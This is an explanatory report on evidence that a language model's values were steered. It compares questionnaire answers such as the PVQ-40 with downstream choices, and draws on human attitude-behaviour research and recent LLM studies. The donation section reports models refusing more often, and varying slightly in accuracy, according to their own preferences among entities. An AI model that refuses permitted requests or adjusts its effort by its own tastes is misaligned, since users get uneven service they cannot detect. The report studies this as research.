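# Stated opinions and downstream choices as evidence that a language model's values were steered

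## What does it mean to say that a model's values were steered?

Value steering is any deliberate attempt to make a language model express, or act on, values that someone has chosen for it. People who steer a model often check the result with a questionnaire. In an invented example, a developer instructs a model to value equality and then surveys it, and the model agrees far more strongly than before with statements about treating everyone alike. The developer then asks it to divide a $100,000 repair budget between a well-off school and a poor one. The model proposes $50,000 for the poor school, up from $45,000 without the instruction, which is a small change compared with the change in its survey answers.

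The survey answers are the model's stated opinions, which it gives when asked directly about its values. The budget is a downstream choice, which the model makes in a task that is not about its values. A mismatch between the two is called a value–action gap, a term from research on similar mismatches between people's attitudes and conduct.

### How people steer a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that developers set by training the model on very large collections of text. Someone can therefore intervene by changing the input text, the weights or the calculation itself. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares all three methods on the same fifty behaviours.

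The easiest way to steer a model is to change the text it is given. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models should follow instructions from the company, developers and users. Developers normally put their instructions in the system prompt. A persona prompt tells the model to answer or act as a described person or character. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) places each of thirty persona descriptions at the start of the system prompt, followed by the task. A persona can be little more than a value. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) uses prompts that begin "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values universalism" and then explain the value, here as tolerance, social justice, equality and care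 for the environment.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples chosen for the purpose, which changes its weights. The effect remains even when there is no prompt.

Activation steering changes a model's activations without changing its prompt or weights. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and they represent the context so far. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains the usual method. Researchers run the model on two contrasting groups of examples, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They then add that direction to the activations while the model runs, multiplied by a number that sets the strength of the steering, and the remaining layers process the altered activations.

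This last method is particularly useful for comparing a model's answers with its actions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* that the same intervention is present at the same strength whether the model is filling in a questionnaire or performing a task. Its effect may still differ between the two, because it also depends on the state the model was already in.

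### The Schwartz values and the PVQ-40

Steering needs a target, and much of this research takes its targets from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), Schwartz treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and differ in importance from one person to the next. The theory names ten of them and arranges them in a circle. Going round it, they are:

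- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- achievement: personal success by social standards
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability
- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms
- tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
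- benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to
- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

Equality belongs to universalism. Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, in that one action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict, since an act that pursues power rarely also protects everybody's welfare. Steering can therefore be judged by its effect on other values as well as on the chosen one. If a push towards universalism worked as the theory describes, benevolence should tend to rise with it and power should tend to fall. *Steering Geometry* (2026) uses the circle this way to evaluate activation steering.

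The standard instrument in this literature is the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40). Each item describes a person in one or two sentences. Schwartz (2021) reports in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that 90% of people finish all forty in four to eight minutes. One portrait describes a woman who thinks it "important that every person in the world be treated equally" and who wants justice even for people she does not know. Respondents are not asked to name or defend a value; they rate how much the person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). The score for a value is the average rating of its portraits. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 5 converts this score to a scale from 0 to 1, so an average of 3.5 becomes 0.50 and 5.5 becomes 0.90.

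### From the questionnaire to the act

Researchers may mean different things when they say that a steered model "behaves" differently. It helps to order the evidence by how much each test differs from the questionnaire.

1. The model agrees with an item. This is the PVQ-40 and everything like it. Agreement is free, since a model can rate every portrait a 6.
2. The model ranks values in the abstract. An older instrument, the Rokeach scale, has people order two sets of 18 values from most to least important, as Schwartz describes. Putting equality first now means putting something else lower, but there is still no situation to deal with.
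3. The model chooses in a written scenario. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turns self-report statements into situations of this kind, so that a general preference for considering other people's perspectives becomes a specific case with a specific course of action to recommend or reject.
4. The model produces text for a user: an essay, a summary, a piece of advice. The user wants the text and has no interest in the model's values. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, argue that this is what "behaviour" ought to mean for a chatbot, because answering users' queries is most of what chatbots do.
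5. The model acts with tools, and the choice takes effect. Here the model is an agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. A harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to use them.

The school budget can sit at several of these distances. It is a written scenario if the developer made up the schools and told the model so, text for a user if a real official wanted a recommendation, and an act if the model can send the payments itself. From the first case to the last, there are fewer hints that values are the topic and more other considerations, such as the state of the two roofs or what the official seems to want. A well-built scenario can still be better evidence than a sloppy agent experiment, because the experimenter knows what the options were and which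 of them best fits the value.

The first two levels clearly count as stated opinion, and the last two as downstream choice. Written scenarios are in between and harder to classify, because a model that picks option B in a story has made a choice of sorts but has also reported what it would do.

### Default gap and steering transfer

The default gap and steering transfer are easy to confuse. The default gap is any mismatch between an unsteered model's answers and its choices. Steering transfer is how much a model's choices shift when steering shifts its answers.

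Kocielnik and colleagues make the same division based on how people use a stated disposition. Some use it as a measurement, asking the model how it would act because a full behavioural test requires more resources. Others use it as a control, writing "be risk-averse" once because a separate policy for every task would take longer to write and audit. Both groups assume that the same disposition underlies what the model says and what it does. The measurement is unreliable if there is a default gap, and the control is unreliable if transfer is poor.

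Which answer someone needs depends on their job. A safety auditor who gives a questionnaire to a finished model is taking a measurement. If the developer has offered improved questionnaire scores as proof that a fix worked, the auditor also needs to know whether the change transfers to the model's choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and risk in real use, and a fix that changed only the answers would widen it. People who personalise models care mostly about transfer. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steers models towards or away from a value and scores how intensely the value then shows. A user who turns equality up presumably wants different advice, not just a model that describes itself differently.

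What social scientists need from a simulated population depends on the study. Yehudai and colleagues want value-prompted models to stand in for human participants, so that researchers can try out hypotheses before paying for a study with people. Faithful survey answers may be enough if that study is itself a survey, but not if it is about who gives to charity.

Transfer can be written as a ratio. Let *s* be the stated score and *b* the behavioural score, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 marking the baseline (the same model on the same task without the steering) and 1 marking the steered model. Then

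*T* = (*b*₁ − *b*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

In the school case, the answers go from 0.50 to 0.90 and the poor school's share goes from 0.45 to 0.50, so *T* = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. This means that behaviour moved an eighth as much as the answers did. A *T* of 1 means that the two moved equally far, and a negative *T* means that the choices moved in the opposite direction to the answers. The ratio is unstable when the answers barely move and undefined when they don't move at all, so a manipulation check, a measurement showing that the steering had some effect, has to come before any claim about transfer.

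Now put a second invented model beside the first.

| | Stated, before → after | Behaviour, before → after | Default gap | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (the schools) | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Model B | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |

Model A began with almost no gap between its stated opinions and its downstream choices, and steering opened one. Model B already had a large gap, which didn't change because steering shifted its opinions and choices by the same amount. Both models end at 0.90 and 0.50, so someone who tested only the steered versions, without a baseline to distinguish them, would find the same mismatch and might well conclude that steering had failed in both.

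The figure of 0.125 may be too low, because fifty thousand dollars out of a hundred thousand is an equal split, which is perhaps exactly what a believer in equality should choose. On that reading, the top of the behavioural scale is an even division, the scores become 0.90 and 1.00, and *T* doubles to 0.25 although the model's allocations are the same. *T* could not have been higher, because the model had reached the top of the scale. Someone who thinks equality means giving more to those who have less would keep the original scale and consider the result weak. *T* therefore depends on what one takes the value to require in the task, and whoever designs the test has to decide that beforehand.

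Stated scores have a similar weakness, because some respondents rate nearly everything as important and others keep to the middle of the scale. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the 21-item version of the questionnaire, therefore recommends comparing value priorities with centred scores, which subtract the respondent's average over all items from the score for each value. The reasoning is that behaviour depends on how a value ranks against other values. Suppose that the equality prompt raised the model's average over all forty portraits from 3.5 to 5.0 while the equality portraits rose from 3.5 to 5.5. Most of the rise in the equality portraits is general agreeableness, and the centred rise is only half a point, or 0.10 on the 0–1 scale. *T* for the same budget is now 0.5.

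Even if both scales work properly, there is no particular reason to expect a *T* of 1. Schwartz stresses that almost any action is relevant to several values at once and that people act on the trade-off among them. A model could give equality more weight and still be right to send money to the school whose roof is about to collapse. *T* is most useful when the questionnaire, task and scoring stay fixed and only the steering varies, as when a researcher compares a persona prompt with fine-tuning on the same school budget. Comparing a *T* from a budget with a *T* from an essay provides very little evidence about which model gave its assigned value more weight.

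## How well do people's attitudes predict what they do?

Social psychologists began debating the value–action gap, the mismatch between what people value and what they do, decades before language models could be steered. They have mostly studied attitudes, which are narrower than values because each is an evaluation of a particular thing or act, such as avoiding red meat.

### LaPiere's hotels

Between 1930 and 1932 Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford University, travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple. American law at the time restricted Chinese immigration and barred Chinese people from owning land, according to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Frankfurt. They stopped at 67 places to sleep and 184 places to eat. Only one of the 251 places turned them away, which LaPiere described as a "rather inferior auto-camp". In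 72 of the restaurants and cafes, LaPiere thought they got better treatment than ordinary customers.

Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. The visits don't seem to have caused the refusals, because 128 establishments that the group had never visited gave nearly the same answers (113 no, 14 unsure, one yes).

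The comparison has serious flaws. A clerk or waiter served the couple, but an owner or manager may have answered the letter. LaPiere was also usually with the couple, although they got service 31 times without him. His letter asked about a "race", so its readers could picture anyone, whereas the couple were well dressed and charming and spoke unaccented English. Strictly speaking, the letter didn't measure an attitude, because LaPiere asked what the owners would do and not how they felt about Chinese guests.

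LaPiere's data also couldn't show whether the more hostile owners were more likely to refuse the couple, because almost nobody refused them in person. He found that people wrote "no" far more often than they acted on it. That could happen even if the written answers perfectly ranked the owners by how likely they were to refuse, with every owner exaggerating by the same amount.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere regarded an attitude as a tendency to act, so he saw the discrepancy as one between people's real attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. That is a narrower lesson than the one he is famous for. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, goes further and calls it nonsense to worry that attitudes fail to match behaviour, since we can infer attitudes only from behaviour, which includes filling in a form.

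### Wicker's review and the repair

Later researchers usually addressed the ranking question with a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship between people's attitudes and what they do. In early studies, attitudes predicted behaviour poorly. In 1937 Stephen Corey compared attitudes to cheating with an objective measure of cheating and got a correlation of .02. Kruglanski et al. describe a study in which Linn asked white women whether they would, hypothetically, pose with a Black man for a photograph that would circulate widely. Linn later asked them to pose, supposedly for a real racial integration programme, and 59% of the women responded differently than they had to the hypothetical request.

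In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies that measured both attitudes and behaviour, and put the average correlation between them at about .15. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so attitudes accounted for roughly 2% of the variation in behaviour. Wicker concluded that attitudes were much more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behaviour than closely related to it. If he was right, there was little basis for campaigns that try to change people's behaviour by changing their attitudes.

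Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that researchers had been correlating mismatched measures of attitudes and behavior. According to their correspondence principle, an attitude predicts an act well when the measures of both specify the action, its target, the context and the time at the same level of detail. In the classic demonstration, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) measured married women's attitudes in four ways and then recorded whether the women used oral contraceptives over the next two years.

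| Attitude towards | Correlation with use |
|---|---|
| birth control | .08 |
| oral contraceptives | .32 |
| using oral contraceptives | .53 |
| using oral contraceptives during the next two years | .57 |

Among the same women, the first measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in use and the last accounts for 32%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from naming the target and the action. This makes sense because a woman who favours birth control may prefer another method or be trying for a child.

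The last question predicts well because it comes close to asking the women to forecast their own behaviour, but for the same reason it explains little. It is also useful only for predicting pill use, so someone who wants one questionnaire to cover essays, advice and budgets has to ask general questions. Using a PVQ-40 portrait about equality to predict how a model divides one school budget is like using the general birth-control question to predict whether a woman takes the pill.

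General attitudes predict a pattern of acts better than they predict a single act. Whether a person recycles on a particular Tuesday also depends on the weather, the distance to the nearest bin and other things, and these other causes partly cancel when a researcher adds up many acts. Suppose that an attitude correlates .30 with each of ten acts and that the acts correlate .20 with one another. The attitude then correlates .57 with the total, though still only .30 with each act. Wicker's average may therefore reflect the habit of testing one act at a time as much as it reflects attitudes themselves.

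The theory of planned behaviour adds the other things that bear on a choice. In this theory, which Ajzen and Fishbein began in the 1970s and Ajzen extended in the 1980s, behaviour follows from an intention, and the intention depends on three things:

- the attitude towards the act, which sums its expected outcomes, each weighted by how good or bad the person thinks it is
- the subjective norm, meaning what other people want, weighted by how much the person cares about complying
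- perceived control, meaning how far the person feels able to do it

The Frankfurt slides give a simplified example about wearing a face mask, in which protection counts +5 and discomfort −3, for an attitude of +2. A student with that mildly favorable attitude might still wear a mask because the university expects it. On this theory, attitude and behavior may be weakly linked because a norm or a lack of control outweighs the attitude.

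The correlations rose when researchers matched their measures of attitude and behaviour more closely. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, put the correlation from the classic reviews, including Stephen Kraus's of 1995, at around .30. Combining six newer meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies), they found correlations with behaviour of .30 for attitudes, across 426 studies, and .42 for intentions, across 465. Controlling for past behaviour cuts both by about half, to .14 and .22. The control matters because people who already exercise, for example, tend both to like it and to keep doing it.

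How well attitudes predict behaviour varies a lot around the averages. Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín found in their 2006 meta-analysis that attitudes predict behaviour better when they come to mind easily and stay the same over time. Stable intentions also predict behaviour better. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, intentions correlated .60 with behaviour among people whose intentions were stable and .27 among people whose intentions shifted.

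### Changing people's intentions and then watching what they do

All of these numbers describe attitudes and intentions that people already had. In September 1963 the psychologist Leon Festinger asked in a presidential address, later published as *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, whether changing a person's opinion also changes their behaviour. He was willing to accept that existing attitudes relate to behaviour to some extent, but he could find only a few studies that had measured behaviour after a change of attitude, and their results ran somewhat against what people expected. His distinction between existing and changed attitudes corresponds to this report's distinction between the default gap and steering transfer.

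Changing an attitude may not change the behavior it predicts, because both may have a common cause. For instance, a religious upbringing could make someone both approve of charity and give to it. A pamphlet that increases their approval doesn't change their upbringing, so it may not change how much they give.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, gathered the evidence that Festinger had wanted. They included only studies that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group, found that the treatment significantly strengthened intentions (a manipulation check), and then compared the two groups' behaviour. Forty-seven experiments qualified.

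Webb and Sheeran report effects as *d*, the difference between the treated and comparison groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The effect was 0.66 for intentions and 0.36 for behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the comparison group on intentions, but only about 64% on behaviour. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

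Behaviour changed a little more than half as much as intentions (0.36 / 0.66 = 0.55). This ratio resembles the transfer ratio *T*, but *d* depends on how much people differ from one another, so 0.55 is not a suitable benchmark for a steered language model.

The figure may also overstate the effect of intentions. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07), yet behaviour still changed by 0.20. Treatments evidently affect behaviour in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they can do the thing. If we take these 15 experiments as a rough baseline, an extra change of 0.59 in intention came with an extra change of 0.16 in behaviour, a ratio of 0.27. This only compares different sets of studies, but it shows why a change in behaviour after steering is weak evidence that the change in stated opinion caused it. However,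 experiments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (*r* = .57), which is hard to explain if intentions have no effect on behaviour.

Conner and Norman summarise three later reviews that used similar designs. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) looked at physical activity, and McDermott and colleagues (2016) looked at activity and healthy eating. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, by Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, included experiments that changed attitudes.

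| Review | Experiments or interventions | What the treatment changed | Size of that change (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | intentions | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | intentions | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | 87 | attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

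The high ratio for attitudes looks odd, because attitudes correlate less with behaviour than intentions do. Part of the reason may be that this review also included studies that followed up only intentions, not behaviour, so the two averages don't come from exactly the same experiments. In every row, behaviour changed, but by less than whatever the researchers had changed.

In Webb and Sheeran's experiments, changed intentions affected behaviour more when people had real control over the act and when the follow-up came within about eleven weeks. They had less effect on acts that people perform often in the same setting. Ouellette and Wood (1998) explain why in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*. Practice in a constant context makes an act automatic, and conscious decisions matter mainly for acts that are new, difficult or done in changing circumstances.

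Ten years after their earlier review, Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, attribute most of the gap to "inclined abstainers", people who intend to act and then don't, and a much smaller part to people who act without having intended to. Some abstainers forget. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young adults failed to carry out an intention after a delay of five seconds, and 24% failed when something else divided their attention. Others have a competing goal or find the task harder than they expected.

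Many studies still measure only intentions. *#LetsUnlitterUK* tested ways to get people to post messages against littering. The best intervention raised intentions to post, but exploratory analyses found no effect on actual posts. When critics objected that a climate study measured only intentions, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Dablander et al* that motivating people is a valid goal in itself. That is fair as long as nobody reports the result as a change in behaviour.

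### Campbell's objection

Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that psychologists had misread LaPiere's study from the start. Writing "no" in reply to a letter is easier than turning away a pleasant couple at the front desk, so a moderately prejudiced owner will do the first but not the second, and this is consistent. An owner who wrote "yes" but refused the couple in person would be inconsistent. LaPiere received only one "yes", so his data can contain at most one such owner.

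In 2010 Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig built a theory on this idea and named it the Campbell paradigm. They treat answers and acts as steps on one ladder, ordered by how much each costs in money, effort or social awkwardness. If *p* is the probability that a person takes a step, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

where *θ* is the strength of the person's attitude and *δ* is the cost of the step. Say that agreeing that "protecting the environment is important" has a cost of −2 and choosing a vegetarian lunch has a cost of 2. Someone with an attitude of 0 will agree with the statement 88% of the time and choose the lunch 12% of the time. A survey researcher would see a hypocrite, but one attitude produces both numbers.

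This makes *T* hard to interpret. Suppose a campaign raises someone's attitude from −2 to 0. Agreement goes from 50% to 88% and vegetarian lunches from 2% to 12%, so *T* is about 0.27. Now suppose it raises another person's attitude from 1 to 2. Agreement has little room to rise and goes from 95% to 98%, while lunches go from 27% to 50%, so *T* is nearly 8. Neither person is inconsistent, and both values of *T* come from the same model of behaviour. A low *T* may therefore mean only that the act was hard to do and the person's attitude started far below the level it requires.

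Critics call the approach circular because it infers an attitude from what people do and then uses the attitude to explain what they do. Kaiser and colleagues reply that researchers can measure the attitude with a questionnaire and test it on separate acts, such as which lunches people actually choose. Someone could also excuse any gap between attitude and act by saying afterwards that the act must have been hard. The theory is useful only if researchers estimate each act's difficulty beforehand, from how often people in general perform it, and then find that few people do the hard acts while skipping the easy ones.

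### Values and imaginary money

Since values are more general than attitudes, the correspondence principle predicts weak links between a value and any one act. Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz tested these links in *Values and Behavior* (2003) by comparing people's values with how often they, their partners or their peers said they performed acts typical of each value. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching acts, while benevolence, security, conformity and achievement were only weakly related. Bardi and Schwartz suspected that social norms weakened the links. If everyone feels pressure to help a friend, people who care little about benevolence help too, so differences in that value predict little about who helps. In the experiments in *Motivated Decision Making* (2002), by Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland, values guided choices when they were central to a person's self-image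 and something in the situation had brought them to mind.

Economists have a similar problem with hypothetical choices. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experiments that compared what people said they would pay or accept with what they did when the money was real. On average, people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three. A written scenario can therefore have the same bias as a questionnaire.

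### What carries over to a language model

The correspondence principle applies almost unchanged to language models, because it concerns the match between two measurements and makes no assumption about what is being measured. A model's general value score should also predict a single essay or budget poorly. It should predict the average over many tasks better, provided that the tasks differ. Running the same school budget a hundred times averages out the randomness in the model's word choices, but not the influence of details such as the leaking roof, which are the same in every run.

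Of the ideas borrowed from research on people, the most doubtful for language models is that acting on an attitude is harder than stating it. A hotel owner finds it harder to refuse a guest in person than by letter, but a model spends no money and risks no embarrassment whether it agrees with a statement about equality or writes a budget that favours the poor school. Other factors may make one output less likely than another, such as a user's evident wishes or what the model learned in training. A researcher could estimate that difficulty from how often unsteered models produce each output, but the assumption that actions are harder than statements for a model would still need testing.

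Forgetting is a poor explanation for a gap between a model's stated opinions and its choices in a short task, since the system prompt is still in the input when the model writes its answer. It could be a better explanation in long agent tasks if the harness shortens or drops earlier text. Habit has only a loose counterpart in models. A deployed model doesn't normally change its weights by repeating an act, but it has trained on enormous numbers of conventional essays and emails, and steering may have less effect where the conventional form is strong. This is a guess by analogy with Ouellette and Wood, and an experiment could test it by comparing routine tasks with unfamiliar ones.

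The human studies also rest on the assumption that the same person fills in the form and later acts. A model often does the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, with no memory of one in the other, and a different system prompt can change its responses in both. In people, stability over time did much to distinguish attitudes that predicted behavior well from those that didn't. For a model, the relevant measure has to be stability across wordings and contexts. Asking people about an intention can change what they do, and researchers can't undo that effect. With a model that keeps no memory between conversations, a researcher can avoid this problem by starting from the same state four times, running the questionnaire and the task each with and without steering.

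## Do models act on the values they state by default?

If language models resemble people, their general values should predict single choices only weakly. In many experiments on models that nobody had steered for the purpose, the results range from an almost perfect match between stated opinions and choices to no detectable link, depending heavily on which choice the researchers studied.

### Choosing between described actions

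*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduced ValueActionLens, which combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, to make 132 settings. Each setting covers 56 values from Schwartz's theory, including equality, loyalty and social power. For every value in every setting, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 "value-informed actions".

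The test has two tasks. A model first rates how far it agrees with a value, and then, in a separate query, chooses between the two actions. Shen and colleagues average the responses over eight wordings of each task and compare them in three ways:

- The alignment rate reduces each response to "agree" or "disagree" and scores the match between the tasks with a statistic called F1.
- The alignment distance keeps the finer scale and takes the absolute difference between the two responses.
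- The alignment ranking orders the 56 values by that distance, to show where the gap is widest in a given country or topic.

F1 can be low here even when most responses match, because it ignores every case in which the model agreed both times. Suppose a model agrees in both tasks on 80 values out of 100, disagrees in both on 5, and agrees in one task but disagrees in the other on 15. Its responses match 85% of the time, but its F1 score is 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 15) = 0.40.

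GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo 0.18, and Shen and colleagues conclude that models' stated values align poorly with their actions. But the mismatch rates they report look much less severe, at 15% for GPT-4o-mini, 19% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and between those figures or just below them for the other five models. Some matches are due to chance, because models agree with most values. Two unrelated sets of answers that were each three-quarters "agree" would match 62.5% of the time, which is still well below GPT-4o-mini's 85%.

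Some mismatches also look defensible. In a setting about work in India, a model disagreed with social power but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Many managers who dislike domineering people do the same. In another case, a model agreed with loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group in public when it disagreed with them. The action it rejected involved unwavering support, which is more than most people mean by loyalty. Shen and colleagues also had annotators from nine of the countries check 90 actions. The annotators judged that 88% correctly reflected the intended stance, so faulty items may account for part of the gap between stated values and actions.

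The test also doesn't quite measure a model's default values, because its prompts begin with phrases such as "Suppose you are from the United States", which act as a light persona prompt. Llama-3.3-70B's alignment rate was 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. This difference could come from the model having less information about Ugandans as easily as from a larger gap between its own stated values and its choices. The "action" is also only a description that the model picks from a pair, so the second task belongs with the written scenarios and is less realistic than advising a real user.

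Two other studies use the same basic design but don't involve countries. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,225 pairs of questions in which each option in one question corresponds to an option in the other. In one pair, the first question is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the second has the model plan activities as a summer camp counsellor. Guessing would give matching answers half the time. Of the twelve models tested, all now old, GPT-4-Turbo did best at 76%, about halfway between guessing and perfect consistency, and Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 49%. However, 101 of the pairs come from an economics textbook and have right answers, so a mismatch there, such as defining GDP correctly but miscalculating it, is a mistake rather than a failure to act on a stated value.

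Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions and followed each with several scenarios. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, and had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians, but chose not to swerve when swerving would hit two people. The share of responses favouring a given principle shifted between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, although it took a side in the scenarios.

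These shifts probably overstate the everyday gap between the values models state and the choices they make, because Gu and colleagues deliberately varied the scenarios to find the point where a model changes its choice. Some of the general questions also don't ask about values. One asks what people do, specifically whether they prioritise looks over money when choosing a partner. A model can answer yes and then pick the richer partner without contradicting itself.

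### The same test on people

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same questionnaire and scenarios. Their dataset, VALACT-15K, starts from 3,000 posts in which Reddit users ask for advice about careers, money, education, relationships or ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions per post, one for each Schwartz value. The twenty actions for each post make up five questions with four options each, for a total of 15,000 questions.

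Ten models from American and Chinese companies and 55 people born and living in the United States answered the PVQ-40 and chose among the actions. Only the 47 people who passed enough attention checks stayed in the analysis. Each respondent has two profiles of ten numbers, one number per value. The first is their centred questionnaire scores, and the second is how often they chose each value's action, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

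The two profiles correlated at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation rests on ten points, one per value, and the usual 95% interval around 0.32 would run from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. The correlations are therefore too imprecise to establish that models share the human failure to act consistently on stated values, or that people are slightly more consistent.

They also compare average profiles, so they show which values are popular overall, not whether the people who care most about tradition choose the traditional option most often. LaPiere's hotel data had the same limitation. The averages could diverge even if every participant followed their own values to some extent, for example because the traditional option usually made poor advice.

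The choices in Huang and colleagues' dataset probably depended more on the quality of the options than on the chooser's values. In their sample question, a separated parent is upset that her three-year-old will meet his father's new girlfriend at a bouncy-castle party. The options are to insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting about the co-parenting agreement, focus on the child's fun, or remind the father of family traditions. Most people would recommend the meeting whatever their values. Across the whole dataset, the correlation between average human choices and average model choices was 0.99, which is consistent with this explanation.

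People show a similar gap between their questionnaire answers and their behavior, so the gap is evidence about the questionnaire as much as about models. A low correlation between the two doesn't indicate a defect specific to language models. But the similarity to people doesn't make the questionnaire any more useful for predicting what advice a model will give.

Models' choices were more alike than people's. Choice profiles correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models, but from −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people. Some of the human spread is noise, since each person answered about 107 scenarios and most models answered 75,000 queries. When people saw the same scenario twice, they chose the same action only 69% of the time. The models still clearly converge, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also finds that all 20 of its models have similar preferences over questions and occupational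 tasks. If models hardly differ in what they choose, there are almost no differences between them for a questionnaire to predict.

### Advice about donations

The UK AI Security Institute found the closest match between stated preferences and behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed frontier models which they preferred in every possible pair of 72 entities that a donor might support. From the 2,556 pairs, the researchers calculated a ranking for each model using Elo, the system that rates chess players. When the models ranked 36 of the entities directly, the order was nearly the same, with rank correlations of .91 to .92 (1 would mean an identical order).

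In separate queries, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. The ranking implied by the answers correlated with each model's preferences at .94 to .98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were .80 to .91. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, and they couldn't see their earlier answers.

Preferences also predicted refusals. Models often declined to choose between two entities, and Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they liked less, with correlations of .57 to .83, a pattern that a user could not notice from a single refusal.

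The correlation is strong partly because the two questions are so alike. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" differ by a few words, and the second prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own tastes. An entity's good reputation in the training text could also make a model both prefer it and recommend it. Slama and colleagues note that they found a correlation but didn't establish that the preference causes the advice. The correlation is still enough to predict what advice a user will get.

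### Working harder for a preferred outcome

Slama and colleagues then tested whether models perform better when an entity they prefer would benefit. They told the models that correct answers to yes/no reading questions would help a user win money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were tiny. Accuracy for the model with the strongest correlation went from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427.

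Slama and colleagues found no effect when the models worked as agents with web search and programming tools. This is weak evidence that there is no effect, because the experiment used only ten entities per model and five runs per task. They warn that it could have missed a small effect.

Another problem with tasks that have right answers is that models may already do their best on them, in which case a preference could lower their scores but not raise them. *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about a related experiment, reports that scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding didn't improve when models were told that the task was extremely important and that they should give their "absolute best effort".

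After that failure, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, switched to four kinds of writing in which quality can vary: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations.

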